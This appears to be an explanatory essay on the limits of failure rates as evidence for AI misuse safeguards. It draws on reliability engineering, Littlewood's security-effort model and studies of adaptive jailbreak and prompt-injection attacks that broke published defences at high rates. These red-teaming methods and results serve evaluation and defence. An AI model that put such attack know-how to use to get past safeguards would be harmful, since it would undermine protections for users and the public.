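# Attackers who adapt and the limits of failure rates as evidence for AI safeguards

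## What has to stay the same for a failure rate to predict anything?

Suppose the developer of an AI model hires testers to attack its safeguards, the measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. The testers make 3,000 attempts, and all of them fail. The developer then puts the model on sale and wants to know how many attempts will succeed over the next quarter. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this kind of problem, but it depends on several conditions, and people who attack AI systems can break most of them.

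Developers usually combine several safeguards against misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who does all of this, checks users' identities and pays for reports of weaknesses. An input that gets past a model's safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cat and mouse"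 game in which developers update their models whenever somebody finds a weakness, and attackers look for the next one.

### How engineers use failure rates

A protection system in a chemical plant or a nuclear power station may sit idle for years until it has to shut the plant down, for example because the pressure has risen too far. Each such occasion is called a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to respond correctly to a demand picked at random.

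Engineers can put an upper limit on that chance, q, even for a system that has never failed. If the demands are independent, the probability of passing n of them in a row is (1 − q)^n. The usual method is to find the q at which a clean record would occur one time in twenty, by solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. For the developer's 3,000 attempts, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 0.1%, 3,000 clean tests in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

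The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for different amounts of risk reduction. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers use the probability of failure on demand for systems in "low demand" mode, which act no more than once a year. The table gives the standard's probability bands for that mode, taken from Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each band.

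| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The developer's 0.1% is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, although test results alone would not qualify the safeguard for either level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design, build and maintain the system. But this comparison is too favorable to the safeguard. A public AI service faces attempts constantly, which would put it in the standard's high-demand mode, where the limits are per hour. The loosest limit, for SIL 1, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If 10,000 attempts arrive in a quarter and 0.1% of them succeed, the service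 has ten breaches in roughly 2,200 hours. That is more than 400 times the SIL 1 limit, if every breach counts as dangerous.

### The conditions behind the number

IEC 61508 attaches five conditions to this kind of statistical testing for low-demand systems, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list:

- the tests have the same distribution as the demands in real use;
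- the test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure;
- an adequate mechanism exists to detect any failure;
- there are more than 100 tests;
- no test fails.

A nuclear protection system can come close to meeting all five. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Failures are also easy to spot, because the reactor should shut down in every simulated incident.

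The developer's 3,000 attempts satisfy the last two conditions on the list. The other three are harder.

To detect a failure, somebody has to read the model's answer and judge whether it would have helped an attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A finding of "no breaches" then depends on what score the graders count as a breach, and on whether they know enough chemistry or biology to score the answers correctly.

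Independence is doubtful too, since testers who find an approach promising tend to try many versions of it. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were variations on 40 ideas, and all versions of an idea give the same result. Then the developer has 40 independent results, and the ceiling is about 7%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the problem more generally, using a model with two numbers: the probability of failure on demand, and the probability λ that a failure is followed directly by another. When λ equals the ordinary failure probability, tests are independent and the usual formula holds. As λ rises, failures cluster, and so do successes, which makes a long clean run less informative. With λ at 0.9, the model gives a ceiling of about 1% after 3,000 clean tests, ten times the independent figure.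 With λ at 1, all 3,000 tests are only as informative as one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

The mix of inputs also has to stay the same between testing and use. A system's operational profile is how often each kind of input reaches it in use, and Bishop and Povyakalo show how much the ceiling on the failure rate can depend on it. In their worked example, engineers run 3,000 tests without a failure, divided among five kinds of input in proportion to how often they expect each kind. One kind is so rare that it gets only six tests. The 95% ceiling for the whole system is about 0.1%. If the rare kind grows from 0.2% of inputs to 10.2%, and the most common kind shrinks by the same amount, the ceiling rises to about 4%, even though the system and its test results haven't changed. This is because six tests without a failure are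 consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% on the rare kind, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%.

Bishop and Povyakalo also propose a remedy, extra tests on the rare kinds. In the example, 300 more tests of the neglected kind bring the worst case down to about 0.22%. This works because the engineers of a power station can list in advance the incidents their system must handle. The developer of an AI model has no such list because attackers invent new methods, and a method nobody has thought of doesn't get tested.

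Suppose that 5% of next quarter's attempts are of a kind that the testers never tried. For the other 95%, the ceiling of 0.1% still stands. For the new kind there is no evidence, so the only safe ceiling is 100%. Together:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

The ceiling has gone up about fiftyfold, and nearly all of it comes from the untested attempts. More tests of the familiar kinds would barely lower it. Even after three million clean tests, it would still be 5%. The developer can't measure that 5% in advance, because it depends on what attackers come up with. The ceiling is a worst case, and the safeguards may stop the new method as well as they stopped the old ones. But the 3,000 tests are evidence of that only if the developer has some reason to think the new method resembles the old ones.

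Over longer periods, the condition to worry about is stationarity, which means that the probabilities in a process do not change over time. For a protection system, a constant probability of failure means "a frozen system in an unchanging environment", as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) puts it. An AI service is unlikely to meet either condition. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. These updates should improve the safeguards, and a developer should not skip them to keep its statistics clean. But after three months of updates, the system in use is no longer the one on which the original 3,000 tests were run.

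### From breaches to harm

A failure rate per attempt says nothing about how many attempts there will be, or about what happens after one succeeds. For a forecast of harm the developer needs all three quantities:

expected harmful outcomes in a period = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × probability that a success leads to harm

If there are 10,000 attempts in the quarter and one success in fifty leads to harm, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 0.2 at a success probability of 0.1% and about ten at 5.1%.

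Clymer and colleagues build their risk model in much the same way. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the expected damage from a success. An "attempt" in their model is not a single request but a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and it succeeds if the novice causes that harm. They assume a fixed number of attempts per year, evenly spread and independent of each other. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. It seems especially doubtful that the rate of attempts would stay constant after somebody releases a universal jailbreak, as their simulation assumes, because a jailbreak that works and is easy to find would presumably draw in people who hadn't bothered to try before.

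Attackers can increase every part of the formula. They can make more attempts, or pass a method on to others who will. They can raise the probability of success by changing their method. They can also make harm more likely after a success by asking for the information they most need and getting better at using it.

The developer sees much less after release than during testing. In a test, its own testers make every attempt, so it sees them all and, if the grading is sound, knows which succeeded. After release, it can count requests, but it can count attempts at misuse only where it recognises them. A filter that lets a harmful request through has usually classified it as harmless, so successful attempts are the most likely to be missing from the developer's records. If the developer records no breaches in a quarter, there may have been none, or it may have missed them.

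Harm is even harder to observe because it happens outside the developer's system, perhaps months later, and tests don't make up for this missing evidence. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly states that red teaming, in which a developer's own or outside testers play the attacker, can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

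So the 3,000 clean tests are evidence about only one of the three quantities, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and attackers can change that probability by switching methods.

### Past, next period, next model

People can use a result like "0 breaches in 3,000 attempts" to support three claims, and the claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The narrowest claim is that these testers, using these methods, got nothing through this version of the safeguards. It describes what already happened, so it requires only competent grading. It doesn't even cover other testers working in the same week, who might have had more skill or patience.

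A developer planning for next quarter needs to claim that the failure rate will hold for that period. That claim depends on the operational profile and on stationarity, and engineers discount old evidence heavily when either is in doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces a summer in the same city. The car's assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult driving situations make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace only about 120 summer ones in the safety argument. Attackers are a harder case because, unlike the weather, they can study a system's weaknesses. An assessor can also look up weather statistics, but it is hard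 to see what a developer could consult to become 90% confident that next quarter's attackers will be no better than last quarter's.

The most ambitious claim is that the rate holds for the next model. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine the equivalent problem for safety software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They make the unusually generous assumption that the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p, exactly. If the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, and knows nothing else about it, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p) × c.

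If the old system's failure rate was 0.1% and we are 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the new system's worst-case failure rate is about 10%. The figure is this high because the worst case assumes that if the new system is worse at all, it fails every time. Evidence about the new system itself would lower the figure, but confidence that it is an improvement guarantees surprisingly little on its own. Even at 99% confidence, the worst case is 1.1%, eleven times the old rate, when both systems face the same demands.

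## Can a security breach be treated like a random failure?

Bev Littlewood, who worked on that calculation for replaced software, had taken up the problem of deliberate attackers decades earlier. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the mathematics of reliability would also work for computers under attack. At the time, evaluators graded a system by the safeguards its designers had built in, under schemes such as the US Defense Department's Orange Book. An owner couldn't conclude from a higher grade that attackers would break in less often. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure how well a system resists attack in use, much as a failure rate measures how reliably a machine runs. They called the work tentative, and much of the paper consists of questions they couldn't answer.

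### Matching breaches to failures

Reliability engineers picture all the inputs that a system might ever receive as a large space. A fault is a region of that space, and when an input falls in the region, the system fails. Littlewood and colleagues look for a counterpart in security to each part of this picture:

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| The conditions in which people use the system | Attackers and their behaviour, together with normal use |
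| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |
| Probability of running for a given time without failure | Probability of resisting a given effort without a breach |

In an AI service, a vulnerability would be a set of inputs to which the model gives harmful help, and a breach happens when somebody enters one of them. Littlewood and colleagues define a breach as any behaviour that departs from the security requirements, including unwritten ones that people could reasonably expect. An owner may therefore decide that an event was a breach only after it has surprised them.

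Some attacks have no good counterpart in reliability. An insider can plant a vulnerability before the system exists, or an outsider can bribe or blackmail the staff without touching a computer. The authors count both as attacks, but their mathematics covers only deliberate attacks on weaknesses that nobody planted maliciously. They leave out planted vulnerabilities because these seemed too hard to model, and accidental breaches because ordinary reliability methods can already handle them.

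### Effort instead of time

The analogy between security breaches and random failures is weakest when it comes to time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but those years are no evidence that it is secure. An attacker can also do much of the work out of the owner's sight, by studying the system offline or practising on a different one. Someone who wants to break an AI service might spend months on a freely downloadable model before sending the service a single request. Some attacks, such as bribery, take almost no time, and a bribe's chance of working depends on its size.

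Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with the effort an attacker spends, which could include money, hours, experience and ability. Cryptographers already reasoned this way informally when they compared the effort needed to read a secret with its value to the attacker. The 1993 paper assumes that a unit of effort exists but does not provide one. Security evaluators now have standardised ratings for attackers' resources, and some researchers estimate the dollar cost of breaking an AI model.

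Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. E is uncertain, so it has a probability distribution, and the security function gives the probability that the system is still unbreached after an effort e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

If effort is measured in hours and R(100) = 0.9, the system has a 90% chance of withstanding 100 hours of attack. The hazard rate, h(e), is the breach rate per unit of further effort, given that the attacker has spent effort e without success. It equals f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E.

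In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ, and effort to breach follows an exponential distribution, with R(e) = exp(−λe). This process is memoryless, so an attacker who has failed for 500 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. The engineers' rule from the 3,000 clean tests then applies, with effort replacing the number of tests. Setting exp(−λe) to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/e, so if attackers have worked for 3,000 hours without a breach, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is one per 1,000 hours of attack.

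A forecast for next quarter would also need an estimate of how many hours attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues leave this out, partly because it is hard to find out and varies so much between settings. They also think it more natural to treat security as the system's ability to resist a stated amount of effort than as an average over what attackers happen to do.

A footnote further restricts E to the first breach through a particular vulnerability. After that breach, more may follow with very little effort, so breaches come in clusters. In reliability, leaving a fault in place produces an especially simple process with a constant failure rate, but this isn't true in security. For example, someone who has found a universal jailbreak can use it again for the next harmful request with almost no effort.

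### Reasons for the hazard to fall or rise

A hazard is constant only if the chance of success per hour doesn't depend on how much effort came before. Littlewood and colleagues give one reason to expect that chance to fall with effort and another to expect it to rise.

The breach rate should fall over time because attackers start with whatever looks most promising. Suppose an attacker has a long list of ideas, each of which takes ten hours to try. The best idea has a 20% chance of working, the next 10%, the next 5%, halving each time. The system has an 80% chance of being unbreached after ten hours and a 67% chance after 40, and all the remaining ideas together only bring that down to about 65%. An owner who measured the breach rate over the first ten hours and assumed it was constant would expect the system to have an 11% chance of lasting 100 hours, when the true chance is about 65%.

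In this example, the system has a good chance of surviving even unlimited effort. Littlewood and colleagues think an attacker might plausibly believe this about a real system. A constant hazard is incompatible with such a chance, because it makes a breach certain if the attacker keeps going for long enough.

The hazard rises because attackers learn from failed attempts. The paper describes an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list without repeating any. If there are 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. After 900 wrong guesses, the next has a 1% chance, and after 999 it is certain to succeed. The attacker can also sell the list of wrong guesses to somebody else, who then needs less effort to get in. Most learning is less tidy than this, but an attacker who finds out why an attempt failed can often make a better one, and so can anybody who hears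 about it.

A clean record is weaker evidence of present security if the hazard has been rising than if it has been falling. Any security function of this kind can be written as R(e) = exp(−H(e)), where H(e) is the hazard added up over all the effort so far. If one team of attackers has spent an effort e without success, the 95% limit on H(e) is about 3, which puts the *average* hazard over that effort below 3/e. If the hazard has been falling, its present value is below the average, so the limit is cautious. If it has been rising, its present value is above the average, and the limit may be too low. For example, a hazard that grows in proportion to effort is always twice its past average. The engineers' rule can therefore still be used when the hazard changes, but only if the developer has grounds for thinking that the hazard is falling.

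Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the two tendencies might cancel, which would make the exponential distribution a reasonable approximation. They don't claim that this happens, and they call for experiments to find out. They also warn that the hazard may neither rise steadily nor fall steadily. For the hazard to stay constant, learning would have to make up for the loss of the best ideas at about the same pace throughout the attack, and it is hard to see what would cause that.

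They have a better argument for a constant rate when there are many attackers. Suppose that people attack a system one after another, and most give up early. Each person's hazard may fall as their good ideas run out, but somebody new is always starting, so at any time the owner faces roughly the same mix of new attackers and ones who are running out of ideas. The owner might then be justified in treating the hazard as constant over the population's total effort. A public AI service probably faces a stream of casual attackers much like this. But they point out that the argument leaves out learning, and it fails if the people who arrive in March have read about what worked in February.

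### Many small attacks or one large one

If every attacker has the same constant hazard and works independently, the probability of no breach depends only on their total effort. A thousand people who each spend an hour would then be as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption "very naïve".

When the hazard rises with effort, one long attack can be far more likely to succeed than many short ones that take the same total time. Suppose that each attacker's hazard grows in proportion to the effort spent, and that a thousand separate one-hour attacks together have a 1% chance of producing a breach. A single attacker who spends a thousand hours is then more than 99.9% likely to succeed, because nearly all of those hours come after a long period of learning.

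A falling hazard reverses the comparison, provided that the attackers think differently from one another. A thousand people would then try a thousand good first ideas, while one person would soon be down to poor ones. If they all have the same first idea, their thousand hours amount to little more than one test, repeated. The paper also raises the possibility that different attackers might be choosing from "the same fairly small finite set" of attacks.

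They also wonder whether a system gives way gradually, as attackers learn more about it, or stands until somebody mounts an attack above some threshold. In the second case, small attacks, however many, would not show the owner what a large one could do. This matters when developers report their testing, because "3,000 hours without a breach" could describe 3,000 volunteers spending an hour each or ten specialists spending 300 hours each. A developer worried about a determined attacker learns much more from the specialists.

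### Inventive attackers and perverse nature

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible attack on a system, even in principle. As attackers get to know a system, attacks that were once unimaginable become possible and then likely. Other attacks become rarer because people abandon approaches that no longer look promising. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has a fixed operational profile, and write that the owner faces "deliberately malign attackers rather than merely randomly perverse nature".

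However, they question how much the distinction matters. To the owner, an inventive attacker and a perverse nature may look the same, since either way the system receives an input the owner hadn't thought of. Engineers regularly discover, once a system is in use, that its specification overlooked something. In another footnote, the authors suggest that nature may even be more surprising than attackers, because attackers and owners are all human and share much of their background.

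Littlewood and colleagues offer a good defence of using probability at all for security breaches. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows, so attackers don't have to behave randomly. The attacker knows which attack is coming but not whether it will work, while the owner may know the system's weaknesses but not which attack is coming. They can therefore give the same breach different probabilities without either being mistaken.

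The paper also describes a way for owners to check their beliefs. In a security test, someone could compare the breaches the owner noticed with all the breaches that occurred. An owner who had missed many of them would have reason to think his view of the system in daily use was also too optimistic, and could correct it if the test resembled real attacks closely enough.

Past failure rates are a much weaker guide to security breaches than to random failures. When engineers prepare for the known faults in a chemical plant's sensors, they don't cause the sensors to fail in new ways, so the past rate of unexpected faults is some guide to the future rate. Attackers, however, look for new methods because the old ones have stopped working. A system's owner can still estimate the probability of a breach next quarter, but has to base the estimate on a view of what attackers will do, which the count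 of past breaches doesn't provide.

### Students attack a university's computers

Littlewood and colleagues proposed settling some of these questions by experiment, using "tame" attackers on a real system. In early 1993, some of them ran a pilot with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, which the researchers believed was the first experiment of its kind.

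The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server that other people at the university were using as usual. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who were ordinary users of the system. They had to work alone and do no damage. Before starting, they described their education and experience. They reported on each attack before, during and after it, covering the time they spent, the resources they used and what they hoped to gain. They also filled in a separate form for each breach. Software logged the commands they ran on the system, more than 73,000 in all.

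Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report. Over seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard, using either existing software or weaknesses the students seem to have known about beforehand. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to take control of the whole system. Some students were disappointed by how easy it was and stopped taking part.

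The administrator noticed very little of this. He took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker, although one student had obtained 28 passwords, including the administrator's own. An estimate of the system's breach rate based on what he saw would have been far too low.

The pilot was less successful at measuring effort. Some students counted time spent planning, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Several worked on more than one attack at a time and couldn't say how long each had taken. Some ran programs on many machines at once, and the researchers did not know how to add the machines' hours to the students' own. They also couldn't quantify skill, or the help a student got from software somebody else had written. Even the number of breaches was doubtful, since one student might report as two breaches what another reported as one. Olovsson and colleagues say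 that the totals of 37 and 25 are not particularly meaningful. Littlewood's theory requires a single measure of effort, and the researchers couldn't construct one after seven weeks of close observation.

### The three phases

Chalmers researchers ran further experiments, including one in which students attacked a network of personal computers (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996, *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion*). From data of this kind, Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that attackers begin with a learning phase, in which they seldom succeed (1997, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*). In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. When those run out, they enter an innovative attack phase, in which they have to devise their own methods and the probability of success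 drops again. A breach during the learning phase is mostly luck, according to their companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997).

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply after all. Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), is more cautious, calling it "not improbable" that an exponential distribution can model attackers' behaviour in this phase. This means the data did not rule out an exponential distribution, but with only a few dozen breaches, they might not have ruled out a slowly rising or falling hazard either.

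Still, the finding is plausible here. The system had plenty of weaknesses that the students could exploit with known methods, so they didn't need to invent anything, and using one method probably didn't make the next much easier or harder. A constant breach rate may be a fair approximation for a poorly defended system whose attackers use familiar tools, and its owner could reasonably use last month's rate to plan for this month.

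The rate may still vary over a whole attack. If the hypothesis is right, the rate starts low, rises when attackers reach the standard methods and falls when they have used them up. Littlewood and colleagues had warned that it might not move steadily in one direction. An owner who projected the rate from the standard phase forward would overestimate the number of further breaches by the same attackers.

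The innovative phase matters more for a well-defended system, but the experiments provide little evidence about it. Few breaches occurred in that phase, so there was less data to fit a distribution to. There is also less reason to expect a constant rate, because success depends on when somebody has a new idea. A developer that blocks every published jailbreak has removed most of the opportunities for standard-phase breaches. The remaining breaches will come mainly from new methods, to which the exponential result doesn't apply. Littlewood and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty and advised researchers to begin with systems of modest security, because only those would have enough breaches to study.

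A method invented in one attacker's innovative phase can become part of many other attackers' standard phase once it is published. Much of what the Chalmers students used was software that other people had written and made public. When somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers who have devised no methods of their own can use it at once. The breach rate may then jump even though the safeguards have not changed, and the low rate beforehand would not have predicted the jump.

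### Little validation since

Many researchers later proposed numerical measures of security. *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), by Vilhelm Verendel, surveyed 90 papers on the subject published between 1981 and 2008. Verendel found that the validity of most of the methods was unclear, because researchers had rarely tested them against data from systems in use or compared them with one another. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from other fields, including reliability, without good evidence that the assumptions held under attack. An owner who relies on one of these methods therefore usually has no record of past predictions by which to judge it, although the survey doesn't show that the methods are wrong.

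Later data cast doubt on one of the borrowed assumptions, that breaches occur independently and at a constant rate. If they did, they would form a Poisson process, in which the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. US Army researchers checked this against reports of infections detected on the networks of several large organisations. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the timing of the reports at some organisations clearly did not fit a Poisson process, and the detections tended to come in bursts.

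These reports record when analysts detected an infection, which may be long after the attacker got in. Some of the bursts may also occur because analysts who find one infection look for others. A developer's own log of jailbreaks has the same weakness. Whatever causes the bursts, they make a quarter with few detections less reassuring, just as clustering did for the 3,000 clean tests.

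## How much does a measured failure rate depend on who is attacking?

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that a thousand people each attacking a system for an hour are as dangerous as one person attacking it for a thousand hours. Researchers can test such doubts directly on AI models by setting different attackers on the same version of a safeguard. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

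These figures are attack success rates, the share of test attacks that succeed under stated rules. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent that reads it will act against its user.

### The same defence, attacked twice

Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers had tested their defences. Most had used lists of existing attacks, or general-purpose attack software run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who change their method to suit the defence and learn from earlier results.

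The table shows their prompt-injection results for two models, with and without seven of the defences. The standard attack is one well-known text. The adaptive attacker is an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per task.

| Defence added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
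| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. A tester who used only that attack would measure a 0% failure rate for all eight systems, but the adaptive search broke the same systems at rates from 47% to 81%. The test set has 80 tasks, so the engineers' 3/n rule would give each system an upper bound of about 4%. That bound is correct for the standard attack but doesn't apply to the adaptive search.

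The failure rate also depends on what the attacker knows. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the researchers gave it no information about the defence, and 95% when they gave it a full description.

Nasr and colleagues state most of the study's limits themselves. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, let the search see the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider might not get. They studied whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They tested each defence on tasks like those its developers had used, so the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the 12 defences. Even in the table, where the tasks are nearly the same, each result comes from a search whose success varies a lot from run to run.

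The near-zero rates described particular attacks, and developers had no grounds for extending them to attackers in general. The 90% rate is also not a prediction of what the next attacker will achieve. The better attacker didn't always need a huge number of queries. In the tasks where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the system.

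### Hundreds of human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person beat every challenge. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the researchers could compare people with the automated search:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Automated search | 69% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
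| All participants together | 100% |

Two other people tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the search. The comparison is rough because participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the search was run only once on each.

The share of submissions that succeeded was far lower, often only a few per cent. In the challenge with MELON, it was at most 2.4% for any of the six model versions that people attacked. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the average participant as a standard, because many submissions in an open competition come from beginners or people who send in lots of poor attempts.

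Some of the per-submission success rates make little sense as measures of the safeguard alone. On the same task, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to fool, but the attackers are a likelier explanation. Different people may have tried the two versions, or the same people may have had more practice by the time they reached the second. The organisers also paid a prize for the shortest successful attack, which gave anyone who had found one a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which would count as another success.

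### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a way to sort out such cases. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. Three things define that probability:

- a goal distribution, D, which fixes what attackers ask for and how often;
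- the attack conditions, C, such as the attacker's resources, information and number of attempts;
- a success criterion, s, which determines what counts as a harmful answer.

The quantity to estimate is then the probability that an attack meets criterion s when its goal comes from D and the attacker works under C. Changing s, D or C changes this quantity, even if the safeguard stays the same. In the table of defences, the two columns for each model differ in C.

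Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates can be meaningfully compared only under two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new treatment is better. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

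One of their worked cases fails the first condition. Researchers reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new jailbreak, against 0.31 for an established method on the same model. For the new method, they collected 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the old method, they collected one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

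Measurement often fails at the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, then on average:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. For instance, its true positive rate t and false positive rate f might be 0.9 and 0.3 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other.

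Such errors matter even more for a good safeguard. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the recorded breaches are false alarms. Missed breaches, by contrast, make a safeguard look safer than it is. If the judge of the developer's 3,000 clean tests detects only half of real breaches, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%.

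Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger effect when they tried eight attacks on three small open models. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Switching from the first judge to the second moved this attack from first to last among the eight. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. The stricter judge seems more accurate here, though the researchers had no independent labels to check either judge against.

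Flawed test requests can also make a failure rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set in which ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that only one would clearly do so if a model complied. A high "failure rate" on such a set is weak evidence about safety.

### Counting attempts

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

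| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The developer saw no failures in testing, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

Nguyen and colleagues show that repeating requests can by itself raise the measured failure rate. They gave an older open model, Llama 2 7B, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they asked for one answer to each request, none of their judges counted any answer as a success. When they asked for 100 answers to each, the stricter judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and the judge that looked for refusals did so for all 50. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic,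 so even the lower figure may include some that would have helped nobody.

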